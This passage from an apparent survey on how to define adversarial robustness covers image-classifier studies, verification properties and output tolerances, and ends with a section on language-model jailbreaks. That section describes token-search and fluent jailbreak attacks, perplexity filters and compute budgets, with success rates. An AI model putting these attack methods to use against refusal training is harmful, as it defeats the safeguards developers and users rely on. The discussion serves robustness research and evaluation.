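When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the digits during training, the models agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended model.

### People at the benchmark radius

MNIST radii of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, or 0.031. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether true classes also change at this smaller radius. They attacked their best model on 10,000 test photographs and fooled it on 2,629. Three members of the team then labelled the attacked versions of those 2,629 photographs, and later the unaltered versions.

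People correctly labelled about 64% of the 2,629 photographs that the attacked model got wrong. Assuming they would label the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set is 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the photographs as invalid because they no longer show their original class clearly. A photograph counted as valid if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence, or if at least two of four raters (three people and the AI model GPT-4) did so with any confidence. In 39% of the invalid photographs, most of the people made the same mistake as the attacked model. Leaving out the invalid photographs raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

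The figure of 90.46% is a rough estimate. It is based on only three people, all of whom worked on the project. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the 2,629 photographs before any attack, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. But the attack was designed to fool the model, and a search for changes that fool people might lower their accuracy further.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that the effect of a change on people depends heavily on its direction. They altered larger photographs, with 150,528 values each, showed each one to people for a fifth of a second, and asked them to choose among nine categories. Changes designed to fool an ordinary network had almost no effect on people at an L2 distance of up to 30. When an adversarially trained network guided the changes, about 90% of people's answers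 at a distance of 30 no longer matched the original category. Random noise and attacks on ordinary networks are therefore poor tests of whether a ball preserves the true class. The result doesn't show that people fail at benchmark radii, because 30 is ten times the radius at which the network was trained.

A change can influence people's choices without altering what they see in a picture. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of one picture and asked, for example, which was more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards that class more often than chance, even when no pixel changed by more than 2 of the 255 levels (Google DeepMind, 2024). This result doesn't justify lowering ε to 2/255, because neither picture looked like a cat. In another test, people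 had unlimited time to classify pictures of cats and dogs altered by up to 32 levels. They misclassified 13.5% of the pictures, compared with 8.9% when the same alteration was applied upside down.

More recent evidence for label changes at 8/255 is informal. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reports showing a lecture audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. Most of the audience saw a road in the altered image of a house and a mountain in the altered image of the sea, matching the attacked model's predictions. Two chosen images can't show how common this is, and Fort was defending his own method. He also found that an earlier attack on his method had exceeded its stated limit. It ran for up to 20 rounds and measured each change from the previous round's image instead of the original, so the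 total change could reach 160/255.

A model can be robust at a standard radius and still draw its class boundaries in places where people wouldn't, although Bartoldson's and Fort's examples might suggest that robust models tend to classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* with four classifiers trained at 4/255. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, and 60 people chose between the two answers. On the pictures where it was one of the two, each classifier matched individual people's choices about half the time, no better than chance. The majority answer of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. These pictures are not small changes to photographs, so the results don't show whether 4/255 is too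 large.

### How far apart the classes lie

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest L∞ distance between images with different labels in four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with fewer classes. They seem to find the opposite of Tramèr and Bartoldson, that the usual radii are well below these distances.

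| Collection | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training image | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every dataset, images from different classes are at least three times the usual ε apart.

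Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when such a gap exists. Suppose images of different classes are always more than 2r apart, and the classifier gives each input the label of the class with the nearest member. If an adversary moves an image by at most r, the changed image is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label stays correct. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training will find such a classifier.

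The proof assumes that every point in the ball around x has the same true label as x. Tramèr and colleagues asked people to label images that were inside the ball but not in the data, and people saw a different digit in some of them. Both results can hold because a gap between data points doesn't determine the true label of every point in the gap. On MNIST, half of the smallest distance between digits of different classes is about 0.37, so balls of radius 0.3 around them don't overlap. A classifier can therefore give every point in a ball the label of its center, including the points where people saw a different digit.

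For example, suppose a fever starts at 38.0 °C and the data contain two patients, one at 37.2 without a fever and one at 38.1 with a fever. Balls of radius 0.4 around these readings don't overlap, so a classifier can label everything from 37.7 to 38.5 as a fever and have perfect robust accuracy, yet be wrong from 37.7 up to 38.0. The true boundary is much closer to the patient with the fever, which can't be determined from the distance between the two readings.

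Two similar-looking photographs can be far apart in L∞ because a single value differs greatly, while an adversary can change what a picture shows by shifting all its values together by a small amount. The gap between these two distances therefore looks especially wide in L∞.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, no classifier seems able to have both perfect robust accuracy and full agreement with people. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect robustness itself is impossible, which is too strong given the distances that Yang and colleagues measured. A classifier could in principle give every attacked photograph its original label, but it would then have to label some pictures as horses when people see something else.

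### Learning when the right radius is uncertain

If nobody knows the right ε exactly, it makes little sense to demand the best possible result at one exact value. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, therefore compare a learner at radius r with its best rival at a slightly larger radius. Given enough training examples, the learner must satisfy, with high probability,

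worst-case error of the learner at r ≤ lowest worst-case error in H at (1 + γ)r, plus η.

Here H is the set of classifiers under consideration, η is a small allowance for error, and γ is the uncertainty about the radius. For example, with r = 8/255 and γ = 0.25, the rival must withstand changes of 10/255.

This small concession greatly reduces the number of training examples that the theory requires. The usual measure of how flexible H is, its VC dimension v, is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Without the concession, the best general bounds can grow exponentially with v. With it, Ashtiani and colleagues need a number of examples that grows roughly as

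d · v · log(1 + 1/γ) / η²,

where d measures the dimension of the input space. Halving γ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises this number by only about a quarter.

Their method was complicated, but Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, found a simpler one whose requirement also grows in proportion to v. If some classifier in H makes no errors at the larger radius, the method works in two steps:

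1. Choose a classifier h from H with the lowest worst-case error on the training data at radius (1 + γ)r.
2. For each new input z, answer with the majority label that h gives within γr of z.

The extra radius covers the inputs used in the vote, which all lie within (1 + γ)r of x if an adversary moves x by at most r. If h is correct throughout the ball of that radius around x, the vote is unanimous. If h is wrong only in small patches, the majority can still be right.

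H may not contain the resulting classifier. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that for some H, no method that always returns a member of H can succeed, even with this concession. Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) show in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* that the vote is unnecessary if, for every classifier in H, each input lies in some ball where the label is constant. Their result also covers neighbourhoods of other shapes, which they enlarge by a fixed margin.

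The concession helps when it is unclear whether ε should be 8/255 or 10/255, but not when the true class changes well inside r, because the learner and its rival are both judged by the original labels.

### Reporting a curve

How much the concession weakens the guarantee depends on how the rival's robust accuracy falls as ε grows. Suppose the best rival has the five distances to failure used earlier: 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.30. At r = 0.06 and γ = 0.25, its robust accuracy is 40% at both r and (1 + γ)r, so the concession doesn't weaken the guarantee. At r = 0.1, its robust accuracy is 40% at r but only 20% at 0.125, so the concession halves the guarantee. A single score at 0.1 would not show this drop.

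Different reasons for choosing ε lead to different values, so no single value suits every reader. A curve of robustness against ε lets a reader worried about camera noise and a reader worried about forgery each find the result at the radius that matters to them.

Plotting robust accuracy against ε can also expose a faulty measurement. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports that one ballot reader's robust accuracy was 0 at ε = 64/255 but 45.3% at 255/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with ε, so the attack must have missed failures at the larger radius. A test at 255/255 alone would not have revealed this.

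Gaziv and colleagues plotted how often people and a robust network stopped choosing the original category as the L2 limit grew. People typically needed a change about twice as large as the network did to reach the same rate. At the limits where people start to change their answers, some of the images no longer look to them like the original class. A model that keeps the original label for those images may be making the mistake that invariance attacks exploit.

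## Measuring change in the output and setting its tolerance

A small change to an input can flip a model's predicted label while barely changing its scores, or change the scores a lot without flipping the label. Whether either counts as a failure depends on the output distance d_Y and the output tolerance δ.

For labels, the usual output distance is 0 if the two labels are the same and 1 if they differ. For any δ from 0 up to, but not including, 1, a model passes only if no permitted input gets a different label. At δ = 1, every model passes. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) defines robustness with a general δ and sets δ to 0 for classifiers. Ordinary misclassification uses the same distance, but measured from the true label instead of f(x).

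Some models return their K highest-scoring labels instead of one. Meng and colleagues mention such top-K outputs as a case where a tolerance for error is practical. For example, d_Y could be 0 if the true label is among the K and 1 if it is not.

### Four properties of a classifier

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compare four properties that different training methods aim at. Let y be the true label of x, and let f(x')_y be the score that the model gives to y at x'. Each property must hold for every x' within ε of x:

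- Classification robustness: y has the highest score at x'.
- Strong classification robustness: f(x')_y ≥ η, where η is a fixed threshold such as 0.52.
- Standard robustness: ‖f(x') − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.
- Lipschitz robustness: ‖f(x') − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x' − x‖, where L is a constant.

Standard and Lipschitz robustness compare the new output with the model's own output on x, so a model that is confidently wrong throughout the ball can satisfy both. Gradient-based training can't use classification robustness directly because picking the highest score is not a smooth operation. Strong classification robustness avoids this problem by requiring one score to be above a threshold, which gradient-based training can work toward.

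The constant L limits how fast the output may change as the input moves away from x. For the linear model with weights 3, −1 and 2, the smallest L that works is the dual norm of the weights, which is 6 if L∞ measures the input change. For a network, multiplying the constants of its layers gives an L that is always large enough, but often much too large. Wurm describes a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, so its true constant is 1. Under L∞, its first layer has a constant of 1 and its second a constant of 2, so the product is 2.

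### Which properties imply which

Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies standard robustness with δ = Lε. If x' lies within ε of x, the output changes by at most L‖x' − x‖, which is at most Lε.

Standard robustness does not imply Lipschitz robustness. Suppose a model values a flat at 300,000 euros if its area is at most 100 square metres and at 305,000 if it is larger. At exactly 100 square metres, the model has standard robustness with δ = 5,000 for any ε. But any increase in area, however small, raises the value by 5,000, so no L is large enough for the Lipschitz condition to hold. This happens only where the output jumps or rises infinitely steeply, although Casadio and colleagues argue that a small enough input change can always break the condition. The output of a ReLU network never jumps or becomes infinitely steep, so some L always works, though it may be too large to be useful.

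Lipschitz robustness at one input also only loosely limits how much the output can differ between two other inputs. Wurm's example is a function that equals x if x is rational and 0 if x is irrational. At 0, it satisfies the condition with L = 1, but it is discontinuous everywhere else. But if the condition holds at every input, the function is Lipschitz continuous, and the value of ε no longer matters, because we can divide the line between two distant inputs into steps shorter than ε and add up the changes.

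Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities and η is above 0.5, because the other labels then share less than half of the total. With η = 0.4, a model could give the true label 0.45 and a wrong one 0.50, and so pass the strong test but fail the ordinary one. The converse can fail too, since a model that gives the true label 0.40 and two others 0.30 each classifies the input correctly but fails the strong test at η = 0.52.

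Standard robustness and classification robustness do not imply each other. If two classes have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a change of 0.02 in each can swap them and change the label. A fall in the top class's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 is 24 times as large but leaves the label unchanged.

The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. If no score moves by more than δ and the margin at x exceeds 2δ, the label cannot change, because the top score falls by at most δ and any other rises by at most δ. In the fall from 0.99 to 0.51, δ is 0.48 and the original margin is 0.98, just above the 2δ threshold of 0.96. If the output change is measured in L2 instead, a margin above √2·δ is enough.

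The margin and a Lipschitz constant L can also be used to calculate a safe radius. If every score changes by at most L times the input distance, the label can't change at any distance below the margin divided by 2L, as long as that distance is within ε. With a margin of 0.98 and L = 5, the radius is 0.098.

Neither property implies the other, but a program that checks one can check the other. Wurm builds a larger network containing two copies of f, one fixed at the original input x and one that receives x'. Its outputs are the differences between the two copies' scores, in both directions, and the constant δ. The constant is the highest output throughout the ball exactly when no score moves by more than δ, so a program can check the standard robustness of f by checking that the larger network's label stays the same.

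Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding both classification properties where possible. They regard a flip from 0.51 to 0.49 as harmless, and a jump from 0.51 to 0.91 as a fault that checking the label doesn't reveal. Two data points with different labels may also lie so close together that their balls overlap, and then no model can satisfy either property at both points. But the flip from 0.51 to 0.49 is the failure that matters if a gate opens only when the label is "staff". Standard robustness suits a system that uses the scores themselves, for instance to decide when to ask a person. Casadio and colleagues admit that L is the hardest parameter to interpret, since few people could say how much probability should change per unit of pixel distance.

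### Testing the four properties

Casadio and colleagues trained small networks on greyscale images from Fashion-MNIST and GTSRB. Fashion-MNIST has ten kinds of clothing at 28 by 28 pixels. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs, and they used a version cut down to ten classes at 48 by 48 pixels. Each network had a hidden layer of 30 units and ten output scores, which were limited to the range from −100 to 100. They did not use softmax because Marabou, the verifier that tries to determine whether any input in a ball breaks a property, couldn't handle it.

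For each collection, they trained one network for accuracy only and three with an added penalty whenever an attack found a violation of strong classification, standard or Lipschitz robustness. The settings were ε = 0.1 under L∞, η = 0.52, δ = 10 and L = 10. The table shows the share of 200 test images at which Marabou found that each property held.

| Trained for | Clothing: classification | Clothing: standard | Clothing: Lipschitz | Signs: classification | Signs: standard | Signs: Lipschitz |
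|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Strong classification | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard | 2.0% | 65.8% | 0% | 3.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Lipschitz | 34.0% | 100% | 0% | 4.5% | 97.0% | 0% |

The networks trained for Lipschitz robustness met the standard property on 100% and 97% of the images, far more than the networks trained for the standard property itself. Casadio and colleagues conclude that it is worthwhile to train for a stronger property than the one to be verified. However, the two training targets differed in strictness as well as in form. With L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the Lipschitz condition lets the scores move by at most 1, while the standard condition lets them move by up to 10. A comparison with a network trained for standard robustness with δ = 1 would have been fairer.

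No network met the Lipschitz property on any image. The verifier, Marabou, may be part of the reason, since Casadio and colleagues describe the property as not yet feasible for it.

The clothing network that met the standard property on every image kept the right label throughout the ball on only 34% of them. With δ = 10, the margin rule guarantees a label only if its score leads by more than 20, and evidently many labels did not lead by that much. Training for strong classification robustness hardly improved classification robustness, although the first is supposed to imply the second. That implication holds only if the scores are probabilities. These networks produced scores between −100 and 100, so the true label could score above 0.52 without having the highest score.

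When Casadio and colleagues instead drew random points from the balls, the points satisfied the standard property 100% of the time and the strong classification property more than 98% of the time. These are percentages of sampled points, not images, so they don't measure the worst case. Adding randomly altered copies of the images to the training data made networks with 100 hidden units easier to attack than networks trained for accuracy alone. It helped a much larger network with 18 layers, but less than the other methods did.

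### Regression and control

A regression model predicts a quantity, so small changes in its output are normal, and δ sets how large a change is tolerated. In *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) call a regressor (ε, δ)-robust at x if its output stays within δ of f(x) for every input less than ε away. Their definition for classifiers has no δ. They also score a model by the share of inputs in a set at which it is robust. Unlike robust accuracy, this share doesn't depend on whether the predictions are right.

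Their models add up the outputs of many decision trees, and each tree's output jumps at certain thresholds, as the flat-valuation model's does. Standard robustness is the natural property for such models, because a threshold very close to x makes the required L very large even if the jump is small.

Some models predict a probability distribution for the quantity. A Gaussian process, for example, gives a mean and a variance at each input. Patanè and colleagues apply δ to the single value that a user would act on, which is the mean under the usual squared-error loss, and they point out that this ignores the variance. Suppose an altered input changes a predicted braking distance from 40 metres, give or take 1, to 40 metres, give or take 15. The model passes for every δ because the mean is the same, although a careful driver would react to the added uncertainty. In classification, the variance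 does affect the result, because the class probabilities average over the model's uncertainty.

In control, the effects of an output unfold over time. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated centimetre-scale glider, modelled on the seed of the Javan cucumber, in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*. Every half second, a small network takes in the glider's position, speed and pitch and shifts the glider's centre of mass to keep it near a sloping target line. They wanted the glider to always stay within a distance y* of the line from some time onwards. This y* is an output tolerance for the whole system, and an engineer can say what it should be.

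No available tool could prove this, so they split the task. In one part, they checked only the network, which must command the glider to pitch down whenever it is at least y* above the line. Marabou could prove this only when y* was at least 46 for an ordinary network and at least 30 for an adversarially trained one. The matching rule for a glider below the line needed a y* of 42 for both networks. The horizontal positions in their data ran only from about 0.5 to 42, and Kessler and colleagues call such wide regions useless in practice.

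In the other part, they used the tool CORA to follow the network and the flight equations together for 20 seconds, from a narrow range of starting heights. The glider always ended within 2 of the line with the adversarially trained network, but not with the ordinary one. They caution that the adversarially trained network may simply have been the better controller.

They also tested standard robustness around the training points, but their choice of tolerance makes the results easy to misread. They set δ to L*/ε, where L* is a chosen constant, although the Lipschitz inequality would give L*·ε. With L* = 0.00001, the ordinary network passed at 96.1% of the points for ε = 0.0001 but at only 17.0% for ε = 0.001. Their formula also made the tolerance ten times tighter for the larger ball, 0.01 instead of 0.1, so the drop doesn't show the effect of the larger ball alone.

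### Working back from a requirement to δ

Engineers often know how much error the whole system can tolerate and must derive the model's tolerance from it. If each unit of output error causes at most K units of system error, and the system can tolerate an error of H, then δ = H/K is safe. Suppose a network locates a landmark in a camera image, each pixel of error shifts an aircraft's computed position by at most 0.25 metres, and the position must be right to within 1 metre. The landmark may then be off by 4 pixels. If the network is already off by 1 pixel on the unaltered image, the adversary may shift its output by at most 3 more.

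Luo et al. (2024), in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, set tolerances for networks that locate several landmarks, or keypoints, on an object. Another program then computes the object's position and orientation from the keypoints. The designers specify the largest acceptable error in position, such as 1 metre. Luo et al. analyse how sensitive the computed position is to each keypoint, and use this to derive a pixel tolerance for each.

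Separate tolerances for each output can be stricter than the requirement. Suppose the position error must stay within 1 metre and equals 0.2a + 0.3b, where a and b are the signed errors of two keypoints in pixels. If both keypoints get the same tolerance, it can be at most 2 pixels, because errors of 2 pixels in the same direction already add up to 1 metre. But errors of 4 and 0 pixels give only 0.8 metres, and errors of 6 and −4 pixels cancel, so both cases meet the requirement even though they fail the separate tolerances.

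Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, test all the keypoint errors together, using a list of linear inequalities to define the acceptable combinations, such as −1 ≤ 0.2a + 0.3b ≤ 1 for errors a and b. They report that this joint test verified many images under strict error limits at which separate tests failed.

Some researchers judge the behavior of the complete system instead of the model's output. Dreossi and colleagues describe work in which an input counts as adversarial only if it makes the system violate its specification. If a car's vision model misreads one camera frame but the car still brakes in time, the input is not adversarial.

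Segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of an image as, say, road, car or pedestrian, needs the same care. A simple d_Y is the share of pixels whose label changes. In an image of a million pixels, a distant pedestrian might cover 2,000, or 0.2%. With δ = 1%, an adversary could erase the pedestrian and the model would still count as robust. Measuring each class separately avoids this. One common measure compares the regions given a label before and after the attack, dividing the number of pixels they share by the number that either covers. For the erased pedestrian, it falls from 1 to 0.

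### Errors with unequal costs

The 0-or-1 distance treats all wrong labels alike, but calling malware harmless usually does more damage than the reverse. Zhang and Evans use a cost matrix C, where C_jk is the cost of an adversary turning an input of class j into one that the model labels k. A cost matrix used as an output distance need not be symmetric, so it may not be a metric, but the worst case is still well defined.

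Their baseline was a digit classifier trained to resist every confusion equally, with ε = 0.2 under L∞. For 10.08% of the 4s, they could not rule out an attack that turns the 4 into a 9. When they trained a network to resist only that confusion, the share fell to 1.02%, and the ordinary error rate fell slightly, from 3.39% to 3.00%. When the network had to resist attacks on any even digit, which involves more confusions, the share fell only from 13.13% to 9.44%.

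Costs can also vary in size. Zhang and Evans had a cheque forger in mind when they set the cost of raising a digit to the square of the increase, so turning a 1 into a 2 has a cost of 1 and turning it into a 9 has a cost of 64. Lowering a digit has a cost of zero. Training with these costs reduced the average cost per image from 2.245 to 0.947. The cost for each image is the sum of the costs of all the wrong labels that they could not rule out. Since a forger can get only one label per image, the worst-case deviation would count only the highest of these costs.

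### Distances between probability outputs

If the output is a list of probabilities, d_Y can compare the lists as wholes. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p, the original list, to q, the new one:

KL(p, q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

It is zero only if the lists are the same, but it changes if we swap p and q, and it has no upper limit. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression*, use a symmetric alternative, which for lists of probabilities is

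CS(p, q) = −ln[(Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ)² / (Σᵢ pᵢ² · Σᵢ qᵢ²)].

The table compares these measures for three changes in a two-class model's probability for the class it originally predicts.

| Change | Label flips | Largest movement | KL(p, q) | KL(q, p) | CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 to 0.49 | yes | 0.02 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0016 |
| 0.51 to 0.91 | no | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 to 0.51 | no | 0.48 | 0.62 | 1.57 | 0.63 |

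The change that flips the label is by far the smallest by all of these measures. A limit on KL can still protect a label because, by Pinsker's inequality, no probability moves by more than √(KL/2). By the margin rule, the label is therefore safe if KL is at most δ and the margin exceeds √(2δ).

The choice of divergence is connected to the choice of loss. As Yu and colleagues explain, training a classifier to minimise the KL divergence from the true distribution amounts to minimising cross-entropy. For a regressor with normally distributed errors, it amounts to minimising squared error.

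### Why attacks maximise a loss

To change a classifier's label, attackers usually maximise a loss such as cross-entropy, which changes smoothly with the input, as a substitute for the 0-or-1 distance between labels. That distance is flat everywhere except at the decision boundary, so its gradient is zero and cannot guide the search.

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that replacing the 0-or-1 error with cross-entropy is sound for training a model but not for attacking it. Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is an upper bound on the 0-or-1 error, so lowering it in training limits the error. Raising it in an attack doesn't guarantee an error, because the bound can rise while the error stays at zero.

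To see when the two agree, let m_j be the score of a wrong class j minus the score of the right class. With softmax, the cross-entropy is

loss = ln(1 + Σ_j e^(m_j)),

where the sum runs over all the wrong classes. With two classes there is only one m_j, and the loss rises whenever it does, so both have the same maximiser. With more classes, many middling scores can add up to a high loss although none of them beats the right class. That is how, in the earlier example with ten classes, a correctly labelled input could have a loss of 1.97. The problem grows with the number of classes. Among 1,000 classes, the right label can win with a probability of 0.002, for a loss of 6.2.

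A high enough loss proves that the predicted label is wrong. If the right label has the highest of K probabilities, its probability is at least 1/K, so the loss is at most ln K. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30 therefore means that the predicted label is wrong. A loss below 0.69 means that it is right, and between these values it could be either.

Liang and colleagues use the largest m_j as the margin, and maximising it avoids this problem. Robey and colleagues prove that an attacker can maximise this margin by maximising m_j for each wrong class in turn and keeping the largest result. The proof assumes that the attacker finds the true maximum, which a gradient search on a neural network may miss. In their tests on robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, an attack of this kind matched AutoAttack, a widely used combination of attacks.

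Maximising a loss can also miss the largest change in the output, because the loss compares the output with the true label or value rather than with the original prediction. Suppose the right label has a probability of 0.51 at x, and permitted changes to x can lower it to 0.31 or raise it to 0.91. Under standard robustness, the worst case is the rise of 0.40, but an attack that maximises the loss against the true label will find the fall of 0.20. Similarly, in regression, if the true value is 10, the model predicts 12, and the adversary can move the prediction anywhere from 9 to 13.5, then 9 is furthest from the original prediction but 13.5 has the largest squared error.

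For standard robustness and regression, an attacker needs no stand-in for d_Y, because d_Y itself usually changes smoothly with the input. The attacker has to start the search at a random point near x, because the deviation at x itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so the slope there gives no useful direction.

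## Language models as a hard case for the definition

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and continues it one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. Text makes all four choices in the definition harder. No change to a text is arbitrarily small, and researchers have no agreed distance between texts. The output is also a text, and the same input can produce a different output each time.

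### Distances between texts

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. It is a metric in the mathematical sense, but it measures differences in meaning poorly. "The loan was approved" and "The loan was not approved" differ by one word, while a faithful paraphrase may share hardly any words with the original.

A tester can instead let the adversary replace words only with synonyms. In *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, Burger and Walter (2025) use a looser rule that limits the share of words that may change and requires the whole text to keep a similar meaning, as measured by an automatic similarity score. They attack LIME, a program that explains a classifier's decision by ranking the words that influenced it. They look for the fewest replacements that change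 the explanation by a threshold amount without changing the classifier's decision. They acknowledge that the choice of threshold is subjective, so they try several.

In one example, replacing only the word "play" with "toy" in "play tennis" reduced the similarity between the old and new explanations to 28.9%. The two verbs can be close in meaning in other contexts, but readers would not accept the swap here.

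Embedding distance compares whole texts. An embedding model turns a text x into a list of numbers e(x), and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026), the neighbourhood contains every text x' with

‖e(x') − e(x)‖₂ ≤ ε,

where every list is scaled to an L2 size of 1. The target is a different model, which classifies the sentiment of financial news. The adversary wants a paraphrase that barely moves e but moves the target's internal representation a long way. Like the learned perceptual distances for images, this measure relies on a neural network's judgement, and the adversary gains wherever the two networks disagree about meaning.

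### When a failed paraphrase search is evidence

In practice an attacker tests a finite list of paraphrases, and a failed search normally rules out only the paraphrases on that list. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a covering condition under which a failed search supports a wider claim.

They assume that q continuous coordinates describe the paraphrases near x, and that both models' representations change linearly with these coordinates. The list must be dense enough that every point within ε − ρ of x has a listed paraphrase within ρ of it. Let s be the most that the target's score can move towards the decision boundary per unit of input distance. The argument then runs as follows:

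1. The adversary's best move of size ε − ρ shifts the score by (ε − ρ)s.
2. Some listed paraphrase lies within ρ of that point, so it shifts the score by at least (ε − 2ρ)s. It also lies within ε of x, so it is permitted.
3. If no listed paraphrase reaches the boundary, the boundary is more than (ε − 2ρ)s away, and no change of size ε − 2ρ or less can reach it.

With ε = 0.5 and ρ = 0.05, a failed search therefore supports a claim of robustness at 0.4.

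The difficulty is that the list may have to be very long. When ε is ten times ρ, comparing volumes shows that it needs at least 9^q paraphrases, where q is the number of coordinates. That is 81 paraphrases for two coordinates, but about 3 × 10³⁰ for 32, the smallest number of coordinates in one of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's experiments. Their paraphrase generator left a median of 35 usable paraphrases per sentence. They also prove a version for randomly drawn candidates, but it requires a continuous distribution, which rules out generators that produce actual sentences.

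Searching only along the direction that changes the score fastest requires checking far fewer points, but those points may not correspond to real sentences. The result also depends on a linear approximation of the score, which fails for larger changes.

If a search finds no failure on 190 randomly chosen sentences, we can be 95% confident that it would find one on at most 1.6% of such sentences. A better search might find failures far more often, and running the first search on more sentences wouldn't rule that out.

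### Perplexity and compute budgets

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks read like ordinary prose and others contain strings of gibberish, so edit distance and paraphrase are poor ways to compare them. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, instead limit how unlikely the text may be.

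An N-gram model estimates the probability of a token from the N − 1 tokens before it, by counting how often each sequence occurs in a large collection of text. Boreiko and colleagues use pairs of tokens, counted in a collection of a trillion tokens, and add one to every count so that unseen pairs keep a small probability. The perplexity of eight consecutive tokens w₁ to w₈ is

(1/P(w₂|w₁) × 1/P(w₃|w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈|w₇))^(1/7),

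which is high when the pairs are rare. The adversary may use a text only if its perplexity stays below 38,276 in a window of eight tokens that slides along the text. This threshold lets through 99.9% of ordinary text, so it is lenient. If six of the seven pairs have a probability of 1 in 100 and the last has a probability of 1 in a billion, the perplexity is only 1,000.

Boreiko and colleagues also record how many arithmetic operations each attack uses, so that they can compare attacks given the same amount of computation. They adapted five attacks to the perplexity limit and ran them on ten small open models with 300 forbidden requests. Success rates were lower than earlier work had reported. Attacks that search directly over tokens still did better than attacks designed to write fluent text. The best token search succeeded on 82% of requests on average, compared with 89% without the limit,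 while the three fluent attacks averaged between 10% and 19%. The limit blocked unadapted token searches almost completely, so a test with unadapted attacks would have made the models look much safer.

A stricter limit gives more protection but rejects more ordinary text. When the limit let through only 95% of ordinary text, the best attack succeeded at most about 25% of the time on one model, compared with about 62% at the original limit. The filter also measures naturalness poorly outside English. After Boreiko and colleagues translated the requests, the filter rejected 68.7% of them in Finnish and 29.0% in German, but none in Chinese.

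A compute budget restricts the search without changing the set of permitted texts. Boreiko and colleagues compared their filter with one that uses a language model's own perplexity. The best attack succeeded on 62% of requests against either filter, but needed about 4.5 times as much compute against the second. With a budget between these two amounts, the second filter would look more robust, although an attacker with more compute could break it just as often. They call this a false sense of robustness. A compute budget can still describe an attacker realistically, but it has to be revised whenever computing gets cheaper or the search improves.

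### When there is no original input

With images, an adversary has to stay near the original because the right answer depends on the input. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack, since "dog" is then the correct label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that jailbreaks lack this constraint. Developers want the model never to give certain answers, whatever the input, so an attacker has no reason to stay near any particular text. The problem becomes

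maximise h(f(x')) over all texts x' in B,

where h measures how harmful an answer is and B contains every text within some budget of length, perplexity or both. The original input x and the input distance d_X have disappeared, and only the output side defines failure. The budget takes the place of ε, and the worst-case harm still never falls as it grows.

Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older ones about images. People can express the same knowledge in many ways, and an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions. They give these reasons against the view that a rule forbidding certain answers should be simpler to enforce than correct labels for every image. Whether the rule should forbid an answer can also depend on the input. If an attacker supplies a harmful text and asks the model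 to repeat it, the answer is harmful but gives the attacker nothing new.

A model that refuses everything is perfectly robust under this definition, just as a constant classifier is under the original one. Testers therefore also have to measure whether the model remains useful. Rando and colleagues note that no fixed test set is enough to determine this for a general-purpose model.

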